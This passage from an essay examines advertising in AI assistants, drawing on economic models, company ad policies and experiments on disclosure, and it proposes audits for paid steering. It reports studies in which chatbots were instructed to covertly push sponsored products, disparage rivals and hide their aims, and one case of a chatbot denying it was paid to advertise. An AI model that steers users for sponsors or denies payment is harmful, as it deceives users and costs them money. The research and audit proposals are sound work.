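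Competition lowered prices and produced the most trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided too little. Reputation had little effect, while liability had a large one. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on goods that buyers can judge after use, where reputation improved the outcome and competition improved it further. The pressures that keep a wine merchant honest may therefore have little effect on a mechanic, whose work customers often cannot judge even afterwards.

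A laboratory market leaves out much of what disciplines a large company. Buyers could remember their own dealings with a seller, but they couldn't see its dealings with others, and there were no reviews or newspapers. Real providers therefore have more to lose by treating customers badly. But it was easier for buyers in the laboratory to tell when they had got too little, because they found out at once that the treatment was worthless, while nothing alerts a user whose assistant has left out the better hotel.

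Dulleck and colleagues also mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons seem to have treated informed patients differently, though there may be other reasons for the gap. If so, the doctors' knowledge didn't protect other patients. Zhang's critical minority protects everyone only if the seller has to treat everyone alike. An assistant can often tell from a conversation how much someone knows about cameras or pensions, so a provider could instruct it to slant its answers only for people who seem unlikely to notice.

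*Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, reaches a similar conclusion about news. In its model, readers cannot observe an outlet's quality, so they think better of one that agrees with what they already believe, and outlets slant their reports accordingly. The slant shrinks when readers later learn the truth, and competition helps by making the truth more likely to come out. This suggests that an assistant can most safely favour a sponsor whose brand the user already likes. A second opinion is also of limited help, because a user who asks two assistants about hotels and gets two different names still does not know which of them took money.

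Software might track platforms' reliability better than people do. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) describes an agent that works for the user, sends each request to several platforms and uses feedback after purchase to record how reliable each one's explanations are. Such an agent could spot a pattern over hundreds of purchases that no shopper would remember. But its feedback would cover only products the user bought, so it could miss a better product that no platform mentioned.

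### Why an intermediary sends people the wrong way

Supermarkets put bread and milk at the back of the store so that shoppers pass everything else on the way. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) calls this search diversion and shows why it can be profitable. In the paper's basic model, an intermediary knows which of two stores each consumer would prefer and earns a fee whenever a consumer visits either. If it sends everyone to their preferred store first, some never visit the other. If it sends some people to the wrong store first, it earns fees on more visits, but consumers expect this and fewer of them use the service. Suppose accurate directions attract 1,000 consumers who make 1.2 visits each, and poor directions attract 900 who make 1.5. At 10 cents a visit, the intermediary earns $120 with accurate directions and $135 with poor ones.

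Diversion is limited in this model because consumers know roughly how much of it to expect. Hidden steering weakens that limit, since people who don't know about it have no reason to stay away. Steering by an assistant may also do more harm, because diverted shoppers in the model still reach the store they prefer after an extra trip, while an assistant's user may never hear of the option they would prefer.

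Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, found that platforms that charge consumers for access have less reason to divert them than platforms that don't. Their earlier paper found that access fees generally reduce diversion without eliminating it. An assistant funded by subscriptions should therefore have less incentive to steer its users, and users on free plans are the most exposed to steering.

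*A Model of Biased Intermediation* (2019), by Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor, shows that whether steering harms customers depends on how sellers make their money. If a seller earns more per customer by offering a worse deal, such as a higher price, a favoured seller will offer a worse deal and customers lose. If what makes a customer more profitable also benefits the customer, as some investments in quality do, the favoured seller has reason to offer a better deal than its rival, and customers can end up better off than with neutral advice. The sponsored flights in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, which cost nearly twice as much as similar unsponsored ones, resemble the harmful case.

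In a 1998 paper that Simon quotes, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". By 2012 Page was running Google, which made most of its money from search ads, and he wrote that users could easily leave because the competition was "only a click away". Zhang cites the later remark in support of competition. The two statements are compatible, because being able to leave helps only users who see a reason to leave.

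### Why rivals may not gain from warning people

An honest rival may not expose a biased assistant, for a reason Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained in a 2006 paper on "shrouded attributes". Suppose a hotel advertises a cheap room and makes its profit on parking, telephone calls and the minibar. A rival with no hidden charges could warn the public, but guests who heard the warning could still book the cheap room and avoid the extras, rather than move to the rival's more expensive room. The rival would be paying for a warning that mostly benefits the other hotel's guests. Similarly, a person who learns that an assistant's shopping advice is for sale could keep using it for free help with essays and spreadsheets, and look for hotels elsewhere. Less wary users would fund the service by following its paid recommendations.

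Competition can remove the profit from deceiving people without ending the deception. The textbook chapter *Asymmetric Information* gives the example of an insect repellent too weak to work. Buyers pay for it because they believe it works, but the producers compete so hard that they earn nothing extra from the fraud. Providers of assistants could end up in a similar position if they spent the money from steering users on better free models and higher message limits. A provider that refused to steer would have less to spend on these, and might well lose users to more generous services, because users can see message limits but not steering.

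### What has happened since ads arrived

One rival tried to warn people about advertising in assistants. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* announced that Claude would carry no sponsored links, no answers influenced by advertisers and no product placements that users hadn't asked for. In its example of a user who has trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would look for the likely cause, while one with ads would also have to consider whether there was something to sell. Anthropic also objects to ads kept separate from the assistant's answers, because they give a provider an incentive to keep people in conversation longer. It argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once they are part of a company's revenue targets.

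The reasoning is sound, but Anthropic also had a competitor to attack. It makes its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gave up less by forgoing ads than OpenAI would have. It also hasn't ruled out changing the policy, saying only that it would be transparent about its reasons if it needed to revisit it. Still, an ad-free pledge is easier to check than a promise that ads don't affect answers, because users would notice if ads appeared in Claude.

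Anthropic ran commercials during the Super Bowl, the biggest advertising event in the United States, with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." According to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, they got a warmer response on social media than OpenAI's commercials, but they may not have changed much behaviour. Forrester polled 409 users of AI answer services in the United States, Britain and Canada that same week, and 83% said they would keep using free versions with ads, while 6% said they would switch to a paid plan. The sample wasn't representative, and people are poor at predicting what they will do. The question was also about ads in general, and someone who tolerates a labelled ad for meal kits might still leave after discovering that a company had paid for the recipe the assistant gave them. Forrester doubts that Anthropic's pledge will last,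 since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed course on advertising.

Experiments in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) suggest that free users prefer an assistant funded by ads, while subscribers prefer to keep their subscriptions. If the people who mind ads most already pay to avoid them, those still on free plans are the least likely to leave over advertising.

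Perplexity is the best example of a provider that dropped ads, citing trust. It began showing labelled ads among its answers in 2024 and said they did not influence its answers. According to heise online's *Fear of losing trust*, the company started phasing out ads at the end of 2025, and its executives told the Financial Times in February 2026 that they had no plans to continue them. One executive said the company dropped ads because they made users question every answer, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"*.

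Market discipline may explain why Perplexity dropped ads, but the company may also have had little ad income to lose. EMARKETER notes that its head of advertising left within nine months, and that it stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025 while it was struggling to make money from AI search. Both explanations may be true, since even a small loss of trust can outweigh a small income.

The executive's remark also points to a weakness in reputation as a check on steering. If ordinary labelled ads make people suspicious of every answer, *d*₀ rises, and the provider loses money to suspicion whether or not it steers. The extra penalty for steering then shrinks, unless steering still adds at least as much suspicion as before. In the example above, suppose labelled ads alone make many more users wary, so that steering adds only 1 percentage point of suspicion instead of 3. The expected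 loss at *e* = 30% then falls from 9 cents to 3, and steering becomes profitable again.

In late March, about six weeks into its ad test, OpenAI said it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users rarely dismissed the ads. It did not say what the metrics were or how large a change they could detect. Six weeks is also a short time for people to change their opinion of a product they may have used for years. The report is some evidence that ads shown separately from answers didn't alarm users at first.

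ChatGPT has meanwhile kept growing, with no mass departure of users since the ads began. In February, around the time they started, Search Engine Land reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, put weekly users at 1.2 billion in early November, up 200 million in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). By December more than 100 million users were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. The two subscriber figures may not count the same plans. Some of the new subscribers may have paid to get rid of the ads, while others may be on the Go plan, which carries ads.

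Users have objected to other changes to AI assistants. According to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, growth slowed in the autumn of 2025 after a backlash against OpenAI's GPT-5 model and as competition increased, and ChatGPT approached a billion weekly users seven months later than the company had projected. People could tell that they disliked the new model, but a slanted recommendation would be much harder for them to notice.

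### What it costs to leave

Zhang's point that users can easily switch chatbots was more clearly true in early 2024 than it is now, because assistants increasingly remember past conversations. Someone who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about their job, diet and children would start with a less informed assistant if they switched. They can copy some of this across by hand, but most people won't do so over a vague suspicion about a hotel recommendation. OpenAI may also use past chats to choose ads, so the memory that makes an assistant harder to leave can also make it better at selling.

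Habit works in the same direction. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, and MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026) says many consumers are settling into routines with a preferred chatbot. People can form these routines even if they use several assistants. A person might write code with Claude but still ask ChatGPT about every purchase out of habit. The reputation condition depends on whether people take their shopping questions elsewhere, which a count of apps per person doesn't measure.

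Bundling makes some assistants even harder to avoid. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* describes how Google has built an AI mode into its search engine and Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Someone who distrusts Meta AI can ignore it, but they will still see it when they use those apps to message their family. Bundling also gives ChatGPT tougher competition, because these assistants reach people who would never have installed a new app. Bundling could therefore make OpenAI more careful but Google and Meta less careful.

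### Why growth cannot settle the question

ChatGPT's growth suggests that its ads aren't harming users in ways they notice, but it doesn't rule out harm they don't notice. If OpenAI had covered the answers with flashing banners, or if users had caught it selling recommendations, more of them would probably have left.

ChatGPT's user growth is not evidence against harm that users miss. Suppose there is a 90% chance that ChatGPT would grow this much if its ads were harmless, and also a 90% chance if some answers were slanted and nobody could tell. Growth is then equally likely in both cases, so observing it should not change anyone's estimate of which is true. Under the reputation condition, harmless ads give users no reason to leave, and with unnoticed steering *d*₁ is so close to *d*₀ that users don't know they have a reason to leave. As noted earlier, there is no sign that a major provider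 practises hidden steering, but the user count doesn't strengthen that conclusion.

The totals are also an imprecise measure of the harm that users do notice, because they include many people who see no ads, and new users can offset the loss of old ones. OpenAI could measure that harm much better by withholding ads from a random group of free users for a year and comparing how many in each group stay. The experiment would still show only how people respond to what they can see.

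## Labels and disclosure: whether users notice and resist paid influence

If users can respond only to what they can see, the obvious remedy is to show them the payment. Labels appeal to people who want little regulation, because the user still makes the choice, and to people who want more, because the provider has to admit that someone paid. But a label protects a user only if they notice it, understand what the payment bought, and can adjust their choice. The losses at each step multiply:

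share of users protected = share who notice × share of those who understand × share of those who can adjust

If 60% of users notice a label, half of those who notice it understand it, and half of those who understand it can adjust for the paid influence, the label protects 15% of users. Each experiment so far covers only some of these steps.

### Noticing the label

Search engines labelled their ads, but many people still didn't recognise them. Lewandowski and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure*, showed screenshots of Google results to a representative sample of 1,000 German users and asked them to pick out the ads. Only a small percentage could reliably tell the ads from the ordinary results. Those ads at least had their own place on the page, whereas a paid recommendation inside an assistant's answer reads like the rest of the text.

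Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and worked products into its answers. They told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality and gave them about half an hour of tasks, such as planning a trip or drafting a cover letter. One group saw no ads, another saw unlabeled ads, and a third saw ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the answer. The link opened a window listing the advertised products and why they were shown.

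The December 2025 version of *Ads That Talk Back*, by Tang, Sun and colleagues, reports that 51.7% of people in the labelled group noticed the link and two clicked on it. (The earlier version gives three clicks in one place and four in another.) Roughly 18 people asked the chatbot itself about the ads. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise, so an assistant can contradict an accurate label in the corner of its own answer.

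Most people who saw ads noticed the products, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Some mistook the links for references. This may be why users of the stronger model, GPT-4o, rated it more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than with no ads. The ratings were lower when the ads had labels, which gives a provider a reason to make its labels as hard to notice as it can.

The groups had only about 60 people each, and the chatbot mentioned advertised products nearly eight times per conversation, probably far more than a commercial assistant would. The link also applied to the whole answer and did not show which sentence was paid for. Separate ads like ChatGPT's should be easier to spot, so the figure of one half is a poor estimate of how many people notice them.

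### The bookshop experiments

Noticing an ad would matter less if people who knew about it still followed the assistant's advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro tested this in two preregistered experiments. The 2,012 participants, all American e-book readers, browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and chose one to receive. The software randomly made a fifth of the displayed books sponsored, so these were no better or worse than the rest on average, and someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

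Participants shopped under one of five conditions:

- Search placement: a normal search page with the sponsored books at the top, without labels.
- Chat placement: an assistant that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. It had no label, and all the books kept their original descriptions.
- Persuasion: an assistant with orders to push people strongly towards the sponsored books and never to disclose this.
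- Persuasion with a label: an assistant with orders to push just as hard, but with a warning beforehand that it would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
- Hidden persuasion: an assistant with orders to push people towards the sponsored books without arousing suspicion.

Each assistant ran on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235b), and the results did not differ significantly between models.

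| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1, before debriefing | Kept the book over $1, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with a label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
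| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

The chat placement result is the most relevant to the ads that providers sell today. Putting the sponsored book first in a chat led people to choose it only 4.4 percentage points more often than search placement did, and the difference was not statistically significant. The book appeared without a label among the assistant's recommendations, so this isn't quite a test of separate ads. But a labelled ad outside the recommendations would presumably have less influence than an unlabelled book at the top of them. The danger seems to come much more from what the assistant says about a product than from where the product appears.

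Once the assistant argued for the sponsored books, the label made little difference. It reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the experiments don't rule out an effect. Even if the true fall were 15 points, about 46% of people would still have chosen a sponsored book, far more than with either kind of placement.

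The comparison also draws on two separate experiments. Salvi and colleagues tested unlabelled persuasion in January and labelled persuasion on 9–11 February, just as the first ads appeared in ChatGPT. If publicity about the ads made people warier of assistants, the label's own effect was even smaller.

More people may have noticed the label than the 39.9% who reported bias. The survey asked whether people had noticed any bias in the recommendations, and someone could see "Sponsored" beside a novel and still think that the assistant had described it fairly. Salvi and colleagues suspect that this happened. Many people may have noticed the label without understanding what it meant for the advice. Those who did report bias named the right books with 87% accuracy in the labelled condition and 80% in the unlabelled one.

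The label also marked only the sponsored book, while much of the persuasion was in the descriptions of the other four. A reader who discounted the praise for the sponsored book could still have been put off the others. In the unlabelled persuasion condition, the models wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they were much more likely to add caveats to the unsponsored books. Faint praise and caveats for the rivals predicted a sponsored choice better than praise for the sponsored book did, though this is a correlation, since the models decided when to use each tactic. The models used almost the same tactics when the books had labels, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

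### Whether people regretted their choice

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Roughly a third kept the book, and the conditions did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, 3.2 points with chat placement, and a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with search.

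The fall was just as large among people who had seen labels and a warning. They evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels. But the explanation also described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have put some of them off.

Salvi and colleagues conclude from these small falls that the assistants had created genuine conviction. This reading is generous, because most participants cared little about the book they had chosen. About two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Someone an assistant had steered to the wrong laptop or pension might react very differently.

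Hiding the persuasion cut its gain over chance by about half but also made it harder to notice. The share of people who reported bias fell to 14.6%, only 3 or 4 points above the placement conditions. That gap is *d*₁ − *d*₀ in the reputation condition, and it is close to the 3 points assumed in the earlier example.

These results show what a provider could do, but no provider is known to do it. The prompts told the models to make sponsored books "significantly more attractive" and to "strongly nudge the user". These instructions were far more forceful than the mild requests in the flight experiments by Wu and colleagues. The books were also cheap, and participants had to agree not to look them up elsewhere. People making an expensive purchase would probably check more. On the other hand, real advertisers would choose which customers to pursue, while the software in these experiments picked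 the sponsored books at random.

### Understanding what the payment bought

A political experiment suggests that a more detailed disclosure can work much better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and measured their support for the policy before and after on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 12.6 points in one group, which saw no label, and by 13.1 points in another, which saw a prominent "AI-generated" label.

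A third group saw the same label with a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions. The card showed which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would try to persuade people, and that it was instructed to hide its aim. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points.

The AI label failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98–99% knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of the people who saw no label falsely remembered one. People did notice the label, since 97.8% of those who saw only this label remembered it afterwards. The experiment was precise enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Notices that identify an assistant as AI, which EU law has required since August 2026 unless that is already obvious, are therefore unlikely to protect anyone from paid advice.

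The card halved the chatbot's influence. Eliminating that influence would not necessarily be better, because the chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, and people can be right to change their minds when an advocate tells them something true. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot. Outside an experiment, some people would read such a card and leave, so the card might protect more people than these figures suggest.

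Other research found no benefit from disclosing a conflict of interest. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants invested small sums of real money in one of two virtual index funds with different fees. For the same amount invested, one fund paid more whatever the market did. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. That share rose to 87.2% when a chatbot promoted the better fund and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one.

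Greubel and colleagues told another group that the chatbot came from their bank and that a participant playing the bank would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. This disclosure made almost no difference to their choices. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 90.0% chose it, but only 35.2% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

### Why the card worked and other disclosures did not

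The disclosures differed in how much they revealed. Greubel and colleagues did not tell investors which fund earned the bank its bonus, so investors who wanted to allow for the conflict could not be sure which fund to be wary of. A suspicious investor could still have guessed that the bank's chatbot would recommend the fund that paid the bank. The "Sponsored" label in the bookshop showed which product was sponsored but not what the assistant was doing to sell it.

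The card in the political experiment disclosed the chatbot's goal and its method. Participants already knew that a campaign promoting the policy had sent the chatbot, and could easily have been suspicious for that reason alone, so the card's details must have added something. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the card only as a whole, so they can't tell which part worked. Learning that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim might have been enough to put people off.

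The level of detail is probably only part of the explanation, because the bookshop's customers were also warned that the chatbot would promote some products. The subject may matter too. Someone who distrusts a political argument can keep the opinion they already had, but a shopper comparing five unfamiliar novels may have no prior opinion, and most of what they know about the books comes from the assistant. The shopper also has less reason to resist, since a sponsored novel may still be good.

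The experiments also measured different outcomes. Support for a policy can shift by a few points, but a shopper either picks the sponsored book or doesn't, so a label could make shoppers noticeably more doubtful without changing which book they prefer. A direct test would compare a card showing shoppers the assistant's actual sales instructions with an ordinary "Sponsored" label.

### Adjusting the choice

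A user who knows that a recommendation is paid for still has to decide how much to discount it. Suppose an assistant gives a sponsored hotel 9 out of 10 and its rival 8. If the payment added half a point, the sponsored hotel's true score is 8.5 and it is still the better choice. If the payment added two points, its true score is 7 and the rival is better. An ordinary label doesn't show how much the payment added, so users will miss some good hotels if they ignore every sponsored recommendation and book some bad ones if they accept them all.

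Being good at the decision doesn't reliably protect people either. Greubel and colleagues looked separately at investors who had put at least two-thirds of their money into the fund. Without advice, 87.7% of them chose the better fund. When the chatbot promoted the worse one, fewer than half did, whether or not they knew about the bank's interest. Some of these investors may have been following a simple rule that happened to give the right answer, such as choosing the lower management fee. A chatbot might easily argue them out of a rule like that.

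Distrust may not do much to protect users. In an experiment that Zac and Gal describe in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, 265 people had €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and could keep the change. Those who shopped with ChatGPT or Gemini reported less trust than those who used ordinary search, but spent more. The increase was largest, at more than a euro on average, for those who used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items. The clothes they bought had no better customer ratings.

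Customer ratings are a rough measure of quality. The experiment also did not test labels, but it does show a gap in what they can cover. Zac and Gal think the assistants raised spending partly by suggesting well-known brands, whereas Amazon's own search favours best-sellers. Nobody had paid ChatGPT or Gemini for these suggestions, so a rule about labelling paid content would not have applied to them.

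Disclosure can also make the advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar more closely gave each of them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, and those who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice than those who did not. People who were told of the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough, and their estimates were worse than those of people who were not told.

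Advisers may exaggerate because they feel freer to do so once they have warned the client, or because they expect the client to discount their advice. Neither explanation seems to apply to the models in the bookshop, where the label hardly changed how they described the books. But a provider could produce the same effect unintentionally. If a label reduced sales and the provider kept adjusting the assistant's instructions to raise them, the adjustments would tend to strengthen the sales pitch.

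### Disclosure as a deterrent

Tang and colleagues suggest some fairly simple improvements to labels, such as highlighting the parts of an answer that a sponsor influenced and letting users ask the assistant why they are seeing an ad. Their participants mostly asked the chatbot their questions rather than following the link, so an assistant should at least answer truthfully when someone asks whether a company paid for its advice.

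Fully disclosing the assistant's instructions might protect users mainly by discouraging providers from selling paid steering. People who saw the card in the political experiment rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, found the campaign's methods less acceptable, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. A provider that had to show a similar card with every paid recommendation might well decide that the revenue wasn't worth the damage to its reputation. That decision would also protect users who never read the card.

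Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the deterrent could weaken as people got used to such cards. It would also work only if the provider described its instructions truthfully. They argue that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because users cannot compare the card with the instructions the assistant actually received.

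## Company promises, self-regulation and outside audits

Users also have to take OpenAI's word that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI may intend to keep that promise, but it could face much stronger pressure to break it in a few years, when advertising may fund far more of the company.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI set out its principles in February, when the ads began. It promised to keep answers independent of ads, to keep conversations private from advertisers, and to let users dismiss ads, see why an ad appeared, delete their ad data and control personalisation. It also promised not to show ads to people who said they were under 18 or who it predicted were under 18, and not to place ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

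Only some of these promises are meant to be permanent. The announcement says that independent answers, private conversations and user control "will always remain true", but also that the advertising program will evolve to support new formats, objectives and ways of buying. Battelle (2026), writing the day after the launch in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, thought this left a very large loophole.

### How the rules have changed

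OpenAI published its detailed advertising rules in March. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* counted four changes to them by mid-August, and the changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) listed seven by 20 November.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the change concerns |
|---|---|---|
| April | Stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice | Where ads may appear |
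| May | Explained how it reviews ads | Enforcement |
| July | Added rules for advertisers and spelled out which health and finance categories it may approve, and in which markets | Who may advertise |
| August | Clarified its rules on housing and job listings | What advertisers may promote |
| August | Permitted ads for legal services in the United States | Who may advertise |
| September | Clarified its right to refuse ads that conflict with its principles, business interests or competitive position | Who may advertise |
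| November | Gave more detail on existing placement and advertiser rules | Both |

Changing who may advertise carries different risks from changing where ads may appear. If OpenAI approves a dental chain as an advertiser, the chain's ad might appear below a question about family holidays, which is fairly harmless. But if OpenAI allows ads in medical conversations, even a shoe company can reach someone who has just asked about exercise and blood pressure. The April change concerned where ads may appear, so it bears more directly on the February promise.

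OpenAI didn't open every conversation about health or money to ads. *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, an article in Marketing Brew, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said suitable contexts might include general questions about diet or budgeting. Marketing Brew also compared archived copies of the policy and found that OpenAI had added personal health conversations to the list of places where ads can't run.

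The two kinds of change can still combine badly. OpenAI may now approve American companies that sell personal loans, while its placement rules keep all ads out of conversations that reveal serious financial hardship. Someone who writes that they are about to lose their home should therefore see no loan ad. But someone who asks only where to borrow $500 by Friday may be just as desperate, and whether they see a loan ad depends on how OpenAI's software classifies the conversation.

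OpenAI has not corrected its February announcement to match. It added new countries to the page in August, but the page still says ads can't appear near regulated topics. A separate OpenAI help page is more accurate. It rules out ads near personal health, mental health and politics, and says some health and finance companies may be eligible to advertise.

Other commitments have become harder to assess as the product has grown. OpenAI tells advertisers that it identifies minors from the age information on an account and from age prediction "where available". It extended ads to logged-out users without announcing it, according to AdExchanger's *Will OpenAI's New Measurement Tools And Ads Manager Prove Its Worth*. Without account information, OpenAI presumably has less evidence of whether a user is a minor.

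In February OpenAI also promised guardrails against narrow targeting. It has since introduced targeting by location and by custom audience, as it told advertisers in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*. A minimum audience size could make these options compatible with the promise, but the promise didn't specify one that OpenAI could be held to. The position of ads on the screen has also changed. In October, Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that OpenAI would test ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

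None of these changes contradicts answer independence. Outsiders discovered or documented most of them by looking at the ads or reading the policy, but they have no similar way to tell whether advertising has begun to affect the answers.

### Whether a promise can bind

OpenAI wrote these rules and can rewrite them. According to eMarketer's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a performance marketing boost*, the company projects $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. It will almost certainly miss the 2026 target, since its run rate reached $1 billion only at the end of August. The 2030 target is forty times the 2026 one, and adding users and ads may not be enough to reach it.

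OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described ads as a last resort in 2024 but said in October 2025 that he actively liked the ones on Instagram, according to *ChatGPT ads are coming*, a blog post by the marketing firm Growl. Changing one's mind isn't dishonest, but a company's promise is weaker than it sounds if it depends on the views of its current management.

A public promise makes steering riskier for the provider, because breaking it would anger users more and could bring legal action for deception. In the earlier example, a billion steered conversations earned a net $20 million, and steering was profitable if the chance of exposure was below 4%. If the broken promise doubles the loss from exposure to $1 billion, steering is profitable only if that chance is below 2%. A provider that puts the chance at 1% would still expect to profit. Promises deter steering much more when someone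 can check them, since an audit that raised the chance of exposure to 10% would bring the expected loss to $100 million, five times the gain.

### What outsiders have checked

The main audit so far is the one behind the Brookings article by Friedler and colleagues. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published it as *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* on 5 August. They created 91 simulated accounts representing people from different income and racial groups, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Using 335 prompts, they held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, about one ad for every 35 conversations.

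The ads were clearly separated from the text of the answers, as OpenAI had promised. Most promoted companies rather than individual products, and about 57% came from retail and information businesses.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see ads. The odds fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to a drop of roughly 64% over $50,000. The study can't explain the pattern. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated users may have talked about different things. The study found no significant link with race, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

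OpenAI had never promised to show richer and poorer users the same number of ads, so a check limited to its promises would have missed the difference. But the study looked at the ads and did not test whether advertisers had influenced the answers.

SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software, ran 50,006 commercial prompts in July and got ads on 25.9% of them overall and on 28.7% of those in its healthcare category. The healthcare figure may conflict with the February promise, but it is hard to tell because, as Search Engine Journal points out, SE Ranking didn't publish the prompts, and a healthcare prompt could be a question about electric toothbrushes. A proper test would use pairs of prompts on either side of OpenAI's boundary, such as a general question about insulin and one from a frightened parent whose child has just been diagnosed with diabetes.

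Researchers can also test how a company enforces its advertising rules by submitting ads. Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021), in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, had volunteers post 477 automatically generated ads on Google and Facebook around the 2018 US election, and found systematic errors in how the companies enforced their political advertising rules. Researchers could submit borderline loan or supplement ads to OpenAI in the same way. But OpenAI requires advertisers to identify themselves truthfully, so the researchers would have to advertise something real under their own names or break the rules.

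Testing with simulated users raises a similar problem. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains that researchers use false identities to test at scale and to control the user history available to a platform. As its title indicates, anti-fraud laws can hinder this work.

### How to test the answers themselves

An auditor could look for paid steering by comparing ChatGPT's answers with and without ads. The obvious comparison is between the Free plan, which has ads, and Plus, which doesn't. But the plans may also differ in the models they offer, and a better model might recommend different hotels for good reasons. A cleaner comparison uses only free accounts, since free users can turn ads off. The auditor would:

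1. create matching free accounts and turn off ads in a random half of them;
2. ask both halves the same shopping questions on the same days;
3. count how often the answers name each advertiser, and record how they describe it and its rivals.

The auditor would need large samples, because a model's answers vary from one conversation to the next. Suppose ChatGPT names a hotel chain in 20% of conversations without ads and 23% of conversations with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 2,900 conversations in each group. This is feasible, since Lurie and colleagues ran more than 40 times that many in one group.

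This comparison would measure zero effect from any influence that reaches both halves, such as a preference trained into the model or written into every user's instructions.

A comparison over time could catch some of this. The auditor records how often ChatGPT names a company before and after it starts advertising, and subtracts the change for similar companies that don't advertise:

effect = (sponsor after − sponsor before) − (similar companies after − similar companies before)

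If mentions of the sponsor rise from 20% to 27% of conversations and mentions of its rivals rise from 20% to 24%, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. Subtracting the rivals' change removes anything that affected the whole industry, such as a new model.

In *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive found that its clients' brand visibility in ChatGPT had been shifting since 1 December 2025 and called this a "smoking gun". But an ordinary model update could have had the same effect, and the first ads appeared more than two months after the shift began.

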